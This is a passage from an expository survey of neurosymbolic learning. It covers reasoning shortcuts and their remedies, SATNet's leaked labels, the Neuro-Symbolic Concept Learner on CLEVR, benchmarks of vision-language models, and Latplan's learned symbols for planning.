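Larger tasks need a computer to count the mappings that fit the data. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, presented rsbench, a collection of tasks that includes a program for this counting. For a rule that requires three bits all to be 1, the program found 6 mappings that fit complete data, one for each ordering of the bits. For exclusive or on three bits, it found 24, because flipping any two bits also leaves the answer unchanged. With a single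 training example, it found 192 for exclusive or and either 48 or 336 for the other rule, depending on the example's label.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a way to check whether exactly one mapping fits, and a procedure that adds constraints until no shortcuts remain. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the label is the difference between two digits modulo 10, a model can read every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, and still get every label right.

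### SATNet and the leaked labels

In 2019 SATNet, a network layer that learns logical constraints from examples, appeared to have learned both the symbols and the rules of Sudoku. Its developers gave it 9,000 grids with handwritten digits as clues, together with the solutions, but not the rules. It solved 63.2% of new puzzles. The developers put the best possible result at 74.8%, because their digit classifier was 99.2% accurate and had to read about 36 clues correctly in each puzzle. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine learning conference.

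*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first version 2020) found that the training program had leaked the digit labels. Training compared SATNet's output with the solution in all 81 cells, including those that already held clues. This does no harm when the clues are symbols, because SATNet copies them to the output unchanged. When the clues are images, the output for those cells is the classifier's prediction, so the comparison gave the classifier the correct label for every clue, or about 326,000 labels over the whole training set.

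Chang and colleagues ran the original program ten times, then hid the clue cells from the comparison and ran it again.

| Sudoku clues | Test accuracy reported in 2019 | Average of ten new runs | With the leak removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 98.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Images | 63.2% | 11.9% | 0% |

Even with the leaked labels, eight of the ten runs on images failed completely. In the two that worked, SATNet began to solve puzzles only after the classifier had learned to read digits. Without the leak, the classifier never did better than chance.

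This is not a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, because the answers were wrong as well as the symbols. But readers of the 2019 paper had inferred from correct answers that the symbols were learned correctly, and shortcuts make that inference unsafe. SATNet could learn rules from symbols, and later work overcame its failure with images. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) added a stage of training on the images, without labels, before the puzzles. SATNet then reached full accuracy in a set-up that ruled out leaks.

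### Labels and concepts measured separately

Bortolotti and colleagues used rsbench to measure how much a system's accuracy on answers can differ from its accuracy on concepts. They trained several systems on three tasks. In the first, the systems added selected pairs of handwritten digits, either both even or both odd. In the second, they had to decide whether pictures of coloured shapes followed the same pattern. The third used computer-generated traffic scenes and a longer version of the driving rule.

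The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both misses and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect result. The first number is for the labels and the second for the concepts. The last column gives the label score in the traffic scenes after the ambulance rule replaced the original one. CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, supplied the input for a small network.

| System | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Driving | Driving with ambulance rule |
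|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog got nearly all the digit sums right while getting nearly all the digits wrong. Its readings included only about half of the ten digits, so it must have read several different digits as the same one. It learned better concepts in the driving task, but its label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 when the rule changed.

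Bortolotti and colleagues chose these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the scores don't measure how common shortcuts are elsewhere. The concept scores for the ordinary network and CLIP are less reliable than the others. Neither system has explicit concepts, so a separate method had to estimate them from the activations, which adds noise.

### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some of the training pictures. This works well but takes a lot of human effort. In the worst case, it requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could otherwise fit the labelled combinations and take a shortcut on the rest. A widely used set of real driving pictures has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow up to about two million combinations.

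A few concept labels have limited benefit. Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a network that has an explicit layer of concepts but learns its own rule for turning them into labels. About 700 examples with labels for nine important driving concepts brought its concept score to 0.61, better than any system in the table. Its label score was only 0.60, which they attributed to the simple form of rule it could learn.

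Labelling typical examples takes less work. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) used one labelled image per concept, plus slightly altered copies of it. The network turns images into vectors, and the average vector of a concept's examples becomes its prototype. The closer a new image's vector is to a prototype, the higher the probability the network assigns to that concept. During training, the system compares sets of concepts that fit the known label and gives the most weight to the sets whose prototypes best match the images.

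On digit sums with pairs of even or odd digits, this raised digit accuracy to 96%, from 27% for a similar system without labelled images. When the task was to judge whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku grid was valid, digit accuracy rose from 32% to 99%. The validity labels alone can't show which digit is which, because swapping two digits throughout a grid, such as the 1s and 2s, never affects whether it is valid. There are therefore 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 equally good ways to name the digits, and one labelled example of each digit is enough to choose among them.

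Prototypes need concepts whose examples look alike, such as handwritten 7s, whereas an obstacle on the road could be almost anything. In the review by Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor full concept labels prevented every shortcut on the real driving pictures. For simple scenes, *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that learns the shape, colour and size of objects with labels for as little as 1% of the concepts, then passes its predictions to a program that learns rules.

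### Remedies without concept labels

Another option is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. The two sums from earlier can be used to test what each addition to the training achieves.

| What the network has to get right | Readings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 that fit |
|---|---|
| The sums | 60 |
| The sums, with a different reading for each digit | 36 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
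| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues recommend combining sums with products, and write that only the correct reading then remains. That is not quite right for these two examples, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Asking which digit is larger is a weak task by itself, but it rules out these swaps. In practice, it is hard to find a natural set of tasks that rules out every shortcut, and then to collect labels for all of them.

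Extra tasks also matter when an agent learns by trial and error. In 2024, Umili and colleagues studied a game in which the agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door. An agent that confuses the names "pickaxe" and "gem" plays this game perfectly well, but it goes wrong if its next task is to fetch only the gem.

Sometimes an engineer can change the rules instead. If the driving rules also state that a red and a green light never appear together, the network can no longer label a pedestrian as a red light in a picture with a green light. This works only if the training data includes such pictures and the engineer knows which rule to add. It does not help with digit sums, because adding a constraint to arithmetic would change the task.

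Reconstruction adds a decoder that must redraw the picture from the predicted concepts. If a network reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the decoder receives the same concept for both and cannot reliably draw the right digit, so reconstruction penalises giving two digits the same reading. In the example, that leaves 36 readings, including the one in which 2 is 4 and 3 is 1, because the decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever the concept is 4. Reconstruction needs no extra labels, but it makes the system larger and harder to train. It may be impractical for a street scene, because most of the picture has nothing to do with the concepts.

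A less demanding method adds an entropy term to the loss. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and the term rewards the network for using all its concepts about equally often over many pictures. This discourages DeepProbLog's tendency to use only half of the digits. But it doesn't train the network to match the right concept to each picture, and nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

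Separate extractors need no labels and reduced the number of mappings in the driving example from 27 to one. But a program first has to find and separate the objects in the picture, and its errors carry over into the concepts. Separating objects also does not help with confusion between properties of the same object. In the shape task, a network may mix up colour and shape when either would lead to the right answer.

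One might also let the network learn any concepts and then rename them. This works if the network has only shuffled the names, for example by labelling every 4 as 8 and every 8 as 4. But if it labels both 3 and 5 as 6, renaming can't separate them.

All of this assumes that people supply the rules. When a system learns the rules too, a wrong reading can combine with a wrong rule to give the right answers, and the number of possible errors can grow enormously. Some of these combinations are harmless, since a system that swaps two names everywhere, including in its rules, has still learned the right thing. Marconato and colleagues report that in other cases, even accurate concepts learned from labelled data do not guarantee that the system learns the correct rules.

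### Systems that report their own ambiguity

When no practical remedy removes all the shortcuts, a system can still indicate which of its concepts are doubtful. Ordinary training does not produce this ability, because a network that has learned a shortcut is usually as confident about its wrong concepts as about its right ones.

A method called bears, published in 2024, trains a group of five to ten concept extractors and rewards them for solving the task in different ways. One might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, while all of them classify green lights the same way. Their averaged predictions are then uncertain about pedestrian and red_light but confident about green_light. This shows people which concepts to distrust, and they can focus their labelling on the most uncertain pictures.

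Most single networks could not express this kind of doubt even if training encouraged it, because they predict each concept independently. Suppose the task is exclusive or and the image shows 1 followed by 0. Two readings fit the data, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a system that expressed the doubt correctly would give each a probability of 0.5. A network that predicts the bits independently would have to give each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1. It would then give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0.25 each, which puts half of its probability on the wrong label. It can put all of its probability on the right label only by giving one reading a probability of 1.

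NeSyDM, a method from 2025, avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones. It needs only one model, and in experiments its confidence matched its accuracy at least as well as with bears. Neither method corrects the concepts by itself. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) works on the concepts directly, using background knowledge about how they are related as a preference during training.

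### Foundation models

Foundation models, which learn from huge collections of text and images before being adapted to a task, may reduce the problem. Captions describe pedestrians and red lights in different words, so learning to match captions to pictures resembles training with concept labels on many tasks at once. Marconato and colleagues think this probably separates elementary concepts such as colour and shape. In the rsbench results, CLIP's performance dropped the least when the ambulance rule replaced the original.

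However, two studies from 2025, by Debole and colleagues and by Wüst and colleagues, found that models trained on images and text sometimes failed to recognise basic visual concepts. Labels from such models are easy to obtain but can introduce new errors into training. In the same year, Stein and colleagues described "symbol hallucinations" in models prompted to name the concepts in an input and write a program that used them to solve a task. Some of the concepts did not match the input, but the programs often still gave the right answer. The theory of reasoning shortcuts does not directly apply here, because no fixed rule caused the ambiguity, but the result looks much the same.

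Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, learn a rule when they are trained on its answers. The rules, which the prompt stated in words, were addition, exclusive or, and a check of whether all objects of the same shape had the same colour. The models trained on pictures with the fewest objects. They did well on new pictures of that kind but failed on pictures with more objects, although the rule had not changed. Larger models were better at recognising the objects but not necessarily at applying the rule.

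Chen and colleagues then separated perception from reasoning. The vision-language model, given a few worked examples in its prompt, only identified the objects in the picture, and a logical circuit compiled from the rule calculated the answer. Given two rows of handwritten digits, the model might output "640, 280", and the circuit would return 920. On pictures with more objects, this arrangement held up better than the models trained on answers. It was also more consistent than two earlier systems, one in which a language model did the reasoning and another in which a language model wrote a program.

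The division also removes the usual cause of shortcuts, because the model doesn't learn its concepts from the final answers. If it misreads a digit, the sum will usually be wrong, and anyone can compare "640" with the picture. But the model had already learned digits, shapes and colours by name. If a task depends on a concept missing from its earlier training, somebody still has to supply examples.

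## Learning words for objects from questions and answers: the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner

Questions and answers about pictures can provide such examples without anyone labelling an object. A person with no colour words could work out what "red" means from a few pictures of cubes, each with the question "What colour is the cube?" and its answer. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) built the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL) on this idea. It learns words for colours, shapes, sizes, materials and spatial relations. NS-CL also has to learn which calculation each question calls for, whereas DeepProbLog applied the same rule of addition to every pair of digits.

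The main test of the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner was CLEVR, a set of 100,000 computer-generated pictures with about a million questions. Each picture shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A typical question is "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?" In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) aimed to stop systems from exploiting biases in the data. In earlier collections, a system asked what covered the ground could guess "snow", because people tended to ask about the ground in snowy pictures. In CLEVR, a network that read only the question got about one colour question in eight right, the rate expected by chance. A computer generated each question from a small program of operations such as "filter" and "count", and found the answer by running the program on a complete description of the scene.

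### From a picture and a question to an answer

NS-CL starts with a detector that draws a box around each object. The detector learned this beforehand from 4,000 CLEVR pictures with the boxes marked. Another network turns the contents of each box into a vector and adds features of the whole picture, because "small" and "left" depend on the other objects. At this stage, NS-CL has not yet classified any object as red or as a cube.

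For each attribute, such as colour or shape, a small network called an operator maps the object's vector into a separate space. Each concept is also a vector in one of these spaces, so red and green lie in the colour space and cube lies in the shape space. NS-CL measures the cosine similarity between the object and the concept, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It then turns the similarity into a probability:

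P(object o is red) = σ((cos(colour(o), red) − γ) / τ)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1, and γ and τ are constants. With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.72 gives a probability of 0.90. Relations such as "left" work the same way, except that the input is the joined vectors of two objects. Training adjusts the operators and the concept vectors.

The parser, a recurrent network, translates the question into a program made of 13 operations. "What is the colour of the cube right of the red matte object?" becomes

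query(colour, filter(cube, relate(right, filter(red matte, scene))))

Executed from the inside out, the program takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red matte one, finds the objects to its right, keeps the cube among them and returns its colour. Before the parser starts, hand-written rules find the concept words and replace each with its type. The parser therefore receives the same input for "red cube" and "green sphere", and it can handle a colour word it was not trained on.

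### Counting red cubes

The last part of NS-CL runs the program. It represents a set of objects as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each object. Each number shows how strongly its object belongs to the set. The operation "filter" replaces each object's number with the smaller of that number and the probability that the object fits the concept. "Exist" returns the largest number in the list, and "count" adds the numbers up.

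For example, the question might be "How many red cubes are there?" and the picture might show a red cube, a red ball and a second red cube in shadow. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Object | Red | Cube | Red cube (the smaller number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Red ball | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Red cube in shadow | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The sum is 1.1, which rounds to 1, but the right answer is 2, so training adjusts the network to raise the sum. Because "filter" keeps only the smaller number in each row, the correction raises "cube" for the first two objects and "red" for the third. Raising "cube" is a mistake for the ball, but a different question about the same picture, "How many cubes are there?", counteracts it. The numbers for "cube" add up to 1.8, close to the right answer of 2, and the sum would approach 3 if the network began to classify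 the ball as a cube. One answer gives little information about any single object, but many questions together can determine what each word means.

As in Logic Tensor Networks, these operations come from fuzzy logic and only approximate the exact probabilities that DeepProbLog calculates. The approximation matters less as training pushes the numbers toward 0 and 1.

### Two training signals

Gradients can train the concepts because a small change in a concept vector slightly changes the final sum. They cannot train the parser in the same way, because a program contains either "count" or "exist" and nothing in between. Mao and colleagues therefore trained the parser with reinforcement learning. The parser samples a program and receives a reward of 1 if the program gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded programs more probable. Later, with the concepts held fixed,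 NS-CL searches all valid programs for a question and finds every one that gives the right answer.

Some of these programs are right only by luck. "The red thing left of the sphere" and "the red thing left of the cube" can pick out the same object in one picture. This is a reasoning shortcut in the program instead of in the concepts. NS-CL deals with it by weighting each program by its present probability. If the parser were choosing from a simple list of programs, the slope for the score of program k would be

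P(k) × (reward of k − average reward)

Suppose the right program has probability 0.3, one that reaches the right answer by luck has 0.1, and one that fails has 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so the slopes are 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24. The right program gains three times as much as the lucky one, which then becomes less probable whenever it fails on another picture. If the lucky program had started with the higher probability, it would have gained more than the right one, so the method needs scenes varied enough to make the lucky program fail.

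The two signals also depend on each other. The parser's reward is informative only if the concepts are good enough for the right program to produce the right answer, and the concepts get useful gradients only from the right program. Mao and colleagues got round this with a curriculum:

1. Short questions about single objects or kinds of object teach colours, shapes, sizes and materials.
2. Questions such as "How many objects are left of the cube?" teach relations, while the concepts from the first lesson stay fixed.
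3. The full range of CLEVR questions follows. The perception networks stay fixed at first, and then everything trains together.

Meanwhile the number of objects in a picture grows from three to ten. When Mao and colleagues removed this gradual increase, the perception network never did much better than chance, even on the easiest questions. When they mixed easy and hard questions from the start, joint training did not converge.

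### Results on CLEVR and other pictures

After training on 5,000 pictures, less than a tenth of the training set, NS-CL answered 98.9% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. The next table compares it with two networks that attend to parts of the image, MAC and TbD. MAC and NS-CL learned without example programs, while TbD trained on 700,000 of them.

| System | All training pictures | A tenth of them |
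|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |

With all the training data, the three systems are almost equally accurate, so accuracy on CLEVR isn't evidence that a system needs explicit concepts. NS-CL is much more accurate than the other two with less data, but the comparison favours it. People had programmed counting into NS-CL, whereas TbD and MAC had to learn it, and NS-CL's detector had learned from additional pictures with marked boxes.

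Mao and colleagues compared the concepts with the objects' true properties, which gives better evidence that the concepts themselves are right. Accuracy was about 99% for colour, shape, size and material, but lower for spatial relations, which CLEVR never asks about directly.

Another test checked whether NS-CL could recombine the concepts it had learned. In one version of CLEVR, the training cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and the cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, and the test pictures swap the two groups of colours. A system can do well in training by using colour to recognise shape. NS-CL did this when it learned everything from the training pictures, and it generalised poorly. It reached 98.9% on the swapped colours only when its operators were trained beforehand and kept fixed. Giving colour and shape separate spaces was therefore not enough on its own to keep the two apart.

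Before a test on larger scenes, NS-CL learned its concepts from short questions about pictures with at most five objects. It then scored 98.8% on pictures and questions of any size, against 91.9% for TbD. Both systems used parsers trained on the full range of questions, so the test shows that the concepts and operations carry over to larger scenes, but not that the parser can understand longer questions than it has seen. Learning a new colour was harder. After training without purple objects and then on 100 pictures that contained them, NS-CL got 93.9% of questions right, about five points more than its rivals.

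On photographs, NS-CL did about as well as MAC and a simple baseline network. A ready-made grammar parser supplied the programs, and the system chose among 18 possible answers. In one example it answered a question about a cake correctly even though it had located a dish instead of the cake.

### What people built in

NS-CL learned without labels for the objects' colours and shapes, but its detector needed boxes marking their positions, so Mao and colleagues' description of it as learning without object labels is only partly true. People also wrote the 13 operations, listed the attributes and the words that count as concepts, and arranged the lessons. NS-CL had to learn what each concept looks like and how to turn a question into a program.

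The list of operations helps NS-CL more than it may appear to, because CLEVR's questions come from programs built out of much the same operations. NS-CL's language could therefore express every question in the test. Johnson and colleagues had warned that a hand-made system with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well there and fail on real pictures. Part of that warning still applies to NS-CL, because it learned its concepts but was given operations that closely match CLEVR's.

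Shahid and Rothe tested the assumption that systematic reasoning follows once symbols are grounded, and they cite NS-CL as an example of that assumption. NS-CL is poor evidence for the assumption because programmers supplied its reasoning.

### Concepts that carry their own programs

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, turned the design into a general account of how an agent could store what it knows. A concept has three parts: its parameters, a program and one or more neural representations. "Orange" takes one object x, and its program filters x using a learned vector for orange. "Left of" takes two objects. An action such as "put x left of y" has a precondition, holding(x); an effect, left-of(x, y); and a network that controls the robot's movements. The effect uses the same "left of" concept that is used to answer questions about pictures, so in principle a robot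 can act on a word it learned from images.

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu claim four advantages for this format: it needs less data, handles new combinations, and lets an agent add concepts one at a time and reuse them in other tasks. Their evidence comes from separate systems for pictures, video, three-dimensional scenes, human movement and robots. One of these, FALCON, learns a new concept from one or a few pictures plus sentences that relate it to known concepts. These systems share little knowledge with one another, so nobody has yet shown the single growing vocabulary that Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu describe. Most of the systems also cannot revise a concept once later concepts depend on it.

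Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu acknowledge that many such systems depend on a fixed program language and a fixed list of concepts. An ordinary programming language with loops would be more expressive, but gradients become unreliable when they pass through long or branching calculations. The list of concepts is easier to extend. A system can use grammar to guess that an unfamiliar adjective names a property of objects, define new concepts in terms of old ones, or use a language model to propose a concept for anything mentioned in a question.

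### Programs written by language models

Since 2023, systems such as VisProg and ViperGPT have used a pretrained language model to write the whole program. The program calls ready-made vision models to find objects and check their properties, so nobody has to train a parser or concept vectors. *Visual Set Program Synthesizer* (2026) extends this approach. It argues that people can read and check such a program, whereas the steps inside a single large network are hidden and too imprecise for counting or filtering.

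The programs are fragile, however, because each step makes a definite decision, so one misidentified object can ruin the steps that follow. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) restored the soft calculation of NS-CL. It draws a red box around an object, queries a vision-language model on whether the object in the box is blue, and uses the relative probability of "yes" as the object's score. A Python program written by a language model then combines the scores, again taking the smaller number for "and" and the sum for "count".

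They compared it with ViperGPT, with the vision-language model InternVL2.5 answering alone, and with LEFT, a successor to NS-CL that trains its concepts on CLEVR but uses a language model as its parser. The last column gives results for finding the object that a phrase describes.

| System | CLEVR questions | Questions written by people | Finding an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 99.5% | 56.7% | 94% |
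| NePTune | 92.7% | 87.7% | 91% |
| InternVL2.5 alone | 90.3% | 86.0% | 27% |
| ViperGPT | 36.1% | 31.1% | 8% |

LEFT's score fell by more than 40 points when people wrote the questions, even though the pictures still showed the same kinds of objects. In a related experiment, Kamali and Kordjamshidi started with a trained system that scored 56.1% on these questions. Replacing its learned concepts with a vision-language model raised the score to 68.5%, and allowing ordinary Python programs raised it to 87.7%. The restricted program language was therefore a bigger obstacle than the learned concepts.

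A language model can also write the reasoning rules. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, started from systems whose operations are written as logical rules, with 72 rules for CLEVR. When a new type of question needs a missing operation, their method prompts a language model with a few examples to write new rules. A logic solver tests the rules, returns any errors to the model for correction, and checks that earlier examples still work. People need to supply only the initial rules and some questions with known answers.

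### Vision-language models without programs

General models now score close to NS-CL on CLEVR. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, Amjith (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, answered 97.4% of 500 CLEVR questions correctly without additional training. On a set of photograph questions that require outside knowledge, it scored only 46.8%. CLEVR has been public since 2016, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi warn that models may have seen popular tests during training, so the CLEVR score may overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar scenes.

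Tests designed to isolate the ability to combine parts are harder. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models count reliably when a picture contains one type of shape but often fail when it mixes several. In *MultihopSpatial*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on 4,500 multiple-choice questions about photographs. The hardest questions combine a property, a position and a comparison, such as asking for the round cup on the right that is furthest away. The models also had to draw a box around the object.

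| Model | Right answer | Right answer and right box |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 57.9% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 47.0% | 4.7% |

The second column measures box placement as well as reasoning, since a model can recognise the right object and still place its box badly. InternVL2.5 may score only 27% at finding objects in CLEVR partly because it has to place the boxes itself, while NePTune gets its boxes from a separate detector.

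Newer models still often fail at some tasks that involve combining shapes. In *PolyComp* (Patel, 2026), models had to choose which of four pairs of pieces made of cubes would fit together into a given solid. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 50.0% of the time, Claude Fable 5 39.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.5%; guessing would give 25%. The task requires rotating shapes in three dimensions, which none of NS-CL's operations can do.

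A model may answer a complicated question wrongly because it failed to recognise a part or because it failed to combine the parts. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, separated the two by testing each part alone and within a longer caption. For example, a model had to prefer "There is a sofa in the image" to the same sentence with "chair", and then make the same choice between two full descriptions of the room. CLIP chose correctly 69.5% of the time on the short sentences and lost only about 2% of that accuracy on the full descriptions, so most of its errors were failures of recognition. Models that generate text recognised more of the parts and also lost little accuracy when combining them.

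Yet all 15 models became less accurate as descriptions grew longer, mainly when the added parts were of the same kind as the part being checked. Adding objects made it harder to check an object, while adding colours or relations had little effect. NS-CL avoids this kind of interference because it scores each object separately, as long as the detector finds them all.

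## Inventing symbols from unlabelled pictures: Latplan

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner learned what "red" looks like, but people had supplied the word, the questions and the operations. Latplan starts with none of these. It trains on pairs of pictures showing a puzzle before and after a legal move, with no labels and no description of the move. From these pairs it produces propositions (statements that are either true or false) and planning operators that use them. It writes the result in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, so that an ordinary planner can use it. Given pictures of the present state and the goal, Latplan returns a series of pictures that shows the solution move by move.

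*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan and tested it on three puzzles. A longer paper with the same main title, by Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), describes a much revised version and tests it on six. One of the six is a 15-puzzle made from a photograph of a mandrill, cut into 16 squares and scrambled. Nothing in Latplan's design refers to squares, tiles or sliding. Latplan learned a model from pictures, with 200 propositions and fewer than 400 actions, and the planner Fast Downward used it to find an optimal 14-step solution to one 15-puzzle.

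### From a picture to a row of bits

Pixels make poor propositions, even though a digital picture already consists of bits. Two photographs of the same arrangement differ in thousands of pixels, so a planner would treat them as different states. Latplan needs an encoding that is the same for every picture of an arrangement, works for arrangements missing from its training pictures, and can be turned back into a picture.

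It uses an autoencoder whose code consists of bits, and each bit serves as a proposition. Rounding the code of an ordinary autoencoder would not work. Rounding has no useful slope for training, and a decoder that has learned from intermediate values cannot draw a picture from zeros and ones. Latplan therefore trains with soft bits that gradually harden:

z = σ((s + noise) / τ)

Here s is the encoder's score for the bit, σ again squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and the noise is a new random number each time. The temperature τ falls from 5 to 0.5 during the first 1,000 of 2,000 rounds of training. If the score and noise add up to 1, the soft bit is 0.55 at the start, 0.65 after 500 rounds and 0.88 after 1,000. The early values vary smoothly enough for training by gradient, and the later ones train the decoder on values near 0 and 1. After training, Latplan drops the noise and sets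 the bit to 1 if the score is at least 0, and to 0 otherwise.

The 8-puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, including those that legal moves can't reach, so 19 bits are enough to number them all. Latplan's codes had 50, 100 or 300 bits, depending on the setting. The most compact code is hard to learn and might not be good for planning, which also requires simple rules for how the bits change.

### From pairs of pictures to operators

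The first version of Latplan created a separate operator for each observed move. If the code changed from 0011 to 0101, the operator required exactly 0011, switched the second bit on and the third off. A planner could use these operators only for moves in the data. The 8-puzzle has 967,680 possible moves, and the later versions had to learn the puzzle from about 5,000 of them.

The second version added a network that sorts moves into actions. One half of the network receives the codes from before and after a move and chooses a single label from a fixed list. The other half receives only the label and the earlier code, and predicts the later code. The label must therefore carry information about what changed, so moves that change the code in the same way tend to share a label. The network is not given the number of actions. In later versions the list has 6,000 labels, and Latplan deletes the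 ones it never uses.

This version could not produce usable operators, because the predicting half could learn any function at all. The effect of an action might depend on the whole state in some complicated way, and writing that out for a planner produced enormous files. The third version solved the problem with a design called back-to-logit, after the technical name for a score before it becomes a probability. It works out each new bit by a simple sum:

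new bit = 1 if m(old bit) + e ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The function m turns the old bit into a score, with m(1) greater than m(0). The number e depends on the action but not on the state. If m(0) is −1 and m(1) is 1, three things can happen.

| e | Old bit 0 | Old bit 1 | Effect of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | sum 2, new bit 1 | sum 4, new bit 1 | switches the bit on |
| −3 | sum −4, new bit 0 | sum −2, new bit 0 | switches the bit off |
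| 0.5 | sum −0.5, new bit 0 | sum 1.5, new bit 1 | leaves the bit alone |

No value of e can flip a bit in both directions. That would require m(0) + e to be at least 0 and m(1) + e to be below 0, which is impossible because m(1) is larger than m(0). Every action therefore has a fixed list of bits that it switches on and another of bits that it switches off, as a planning operator does. In practice, training can make m(1) smaller than m(0) for some bit, and Latplan then has to split the action into one version for each old value of that bit. This is usually rare, but for the box-pushing game Sokoban it turned 1,115 actions into more than 47,000.

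Latplan trains the autoencoder and the operators together, so the bits adapt to the rules. Asai and colleagues use a cube to show that the choice of encoding determines how simple the rules can be. The cube's eight corners are states and its edges are moves. If each corner's three bits are its coordinates, every move changes one bit, and six operators cover all the moves. In an example with the same eight codes shuffled among the corners, the moves need 18 operators.

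Some puzzles are hard to describe with simple rules in any obvious vocabulary. In LightsOut, pressing a light on a 5 × 5 board flips that light and its neighbours, which operators with fixed effects cannot express directly. A programmer using one proposition per light would need 512 operators, one for each light and each on/off pattern of the lights it affects, whereas Latplan learned 941 operators.

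The third version looked for an action's preconditions by finding bits that had the same value whenever the action occurred. It missed conditions that involve combinations of bits, such as two bits that always differ, because neither bit has a constant value. The fourth version added a copy of the back-to-logit network that runs backward in time. The copy receives the action and the code from after the move, and has to reconstruct the code from before. If running the action backward always switches a bit on, that bit must have been on beforehand, so it is a precondition. The copy also pushes training toward bits and actions whose preconditions are plain lists of bit values.

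### When one scene gets several codes

An autoencoder can redraw every picture well and still produce codes that are useless to a planner. If the code has more bits than the pictures require, the decoder learns to ignore some of them. The encoder's scores for these spare bits can stay close to 0, so a little noise in the picture is enough to flip them. Asai and colleagues call this the symbol stability problem.

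Suppose a code has six bits, of which the first four record the arrangement and the last two record nothing.

| Picture | Code |
|---|---|
| Start | 1010 00 |
| Goal, clean picture | 0110 00 |
| Goal, slightly noisy picture | 0110 10 |

One operator switches the first bit off and the second on. Applying it to the start state gives 0110 00, which solves the puzzle. But if the user supplied the noisy picture of the goal, the goal is encoded as 0110 10, so the planner keeps searching. If no operator changes the fifth bit, the planner searches every state it can reach and reports that there is no solution. If some operator does change that bit, the plan may include an unnecessary move. Spare bits also enlarge the search, because the planner treats each code for the same arrangement as a different state. Two spare bits give each arrangement four possible codes, and twenty give it more than a million.

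Asai and colleagues describe the fault as a lack of designation, in Newell and Simon's sense, because the value of such a bit is not tied to anything in the scene. Removing the random noise after training deals with only half of the problem, since the pictures themselves still vary. The usual training method also encourages unstable bits. It adds a penalty that grows as a bit's probability of being on, q, moves away from a target ε:

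penalty = q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

The usual target is 0.5, so a bit that is equally likely to be on or off incurs no penalty, while one that is certainly on or certainly off incurs a penalty of 0.69. Asai and colleagues changed the target to 0.1. The penalty is then 0.51 for a bit that is equally likely to be on or off, 2.30 for one that is certainly on, and only 0.11 for one that is certainly off. Bits now stay off unless turning them on improves the redrawn picture enough to outweigh the penalty. Planners similarly treat any fact missing from the description of a state as false.

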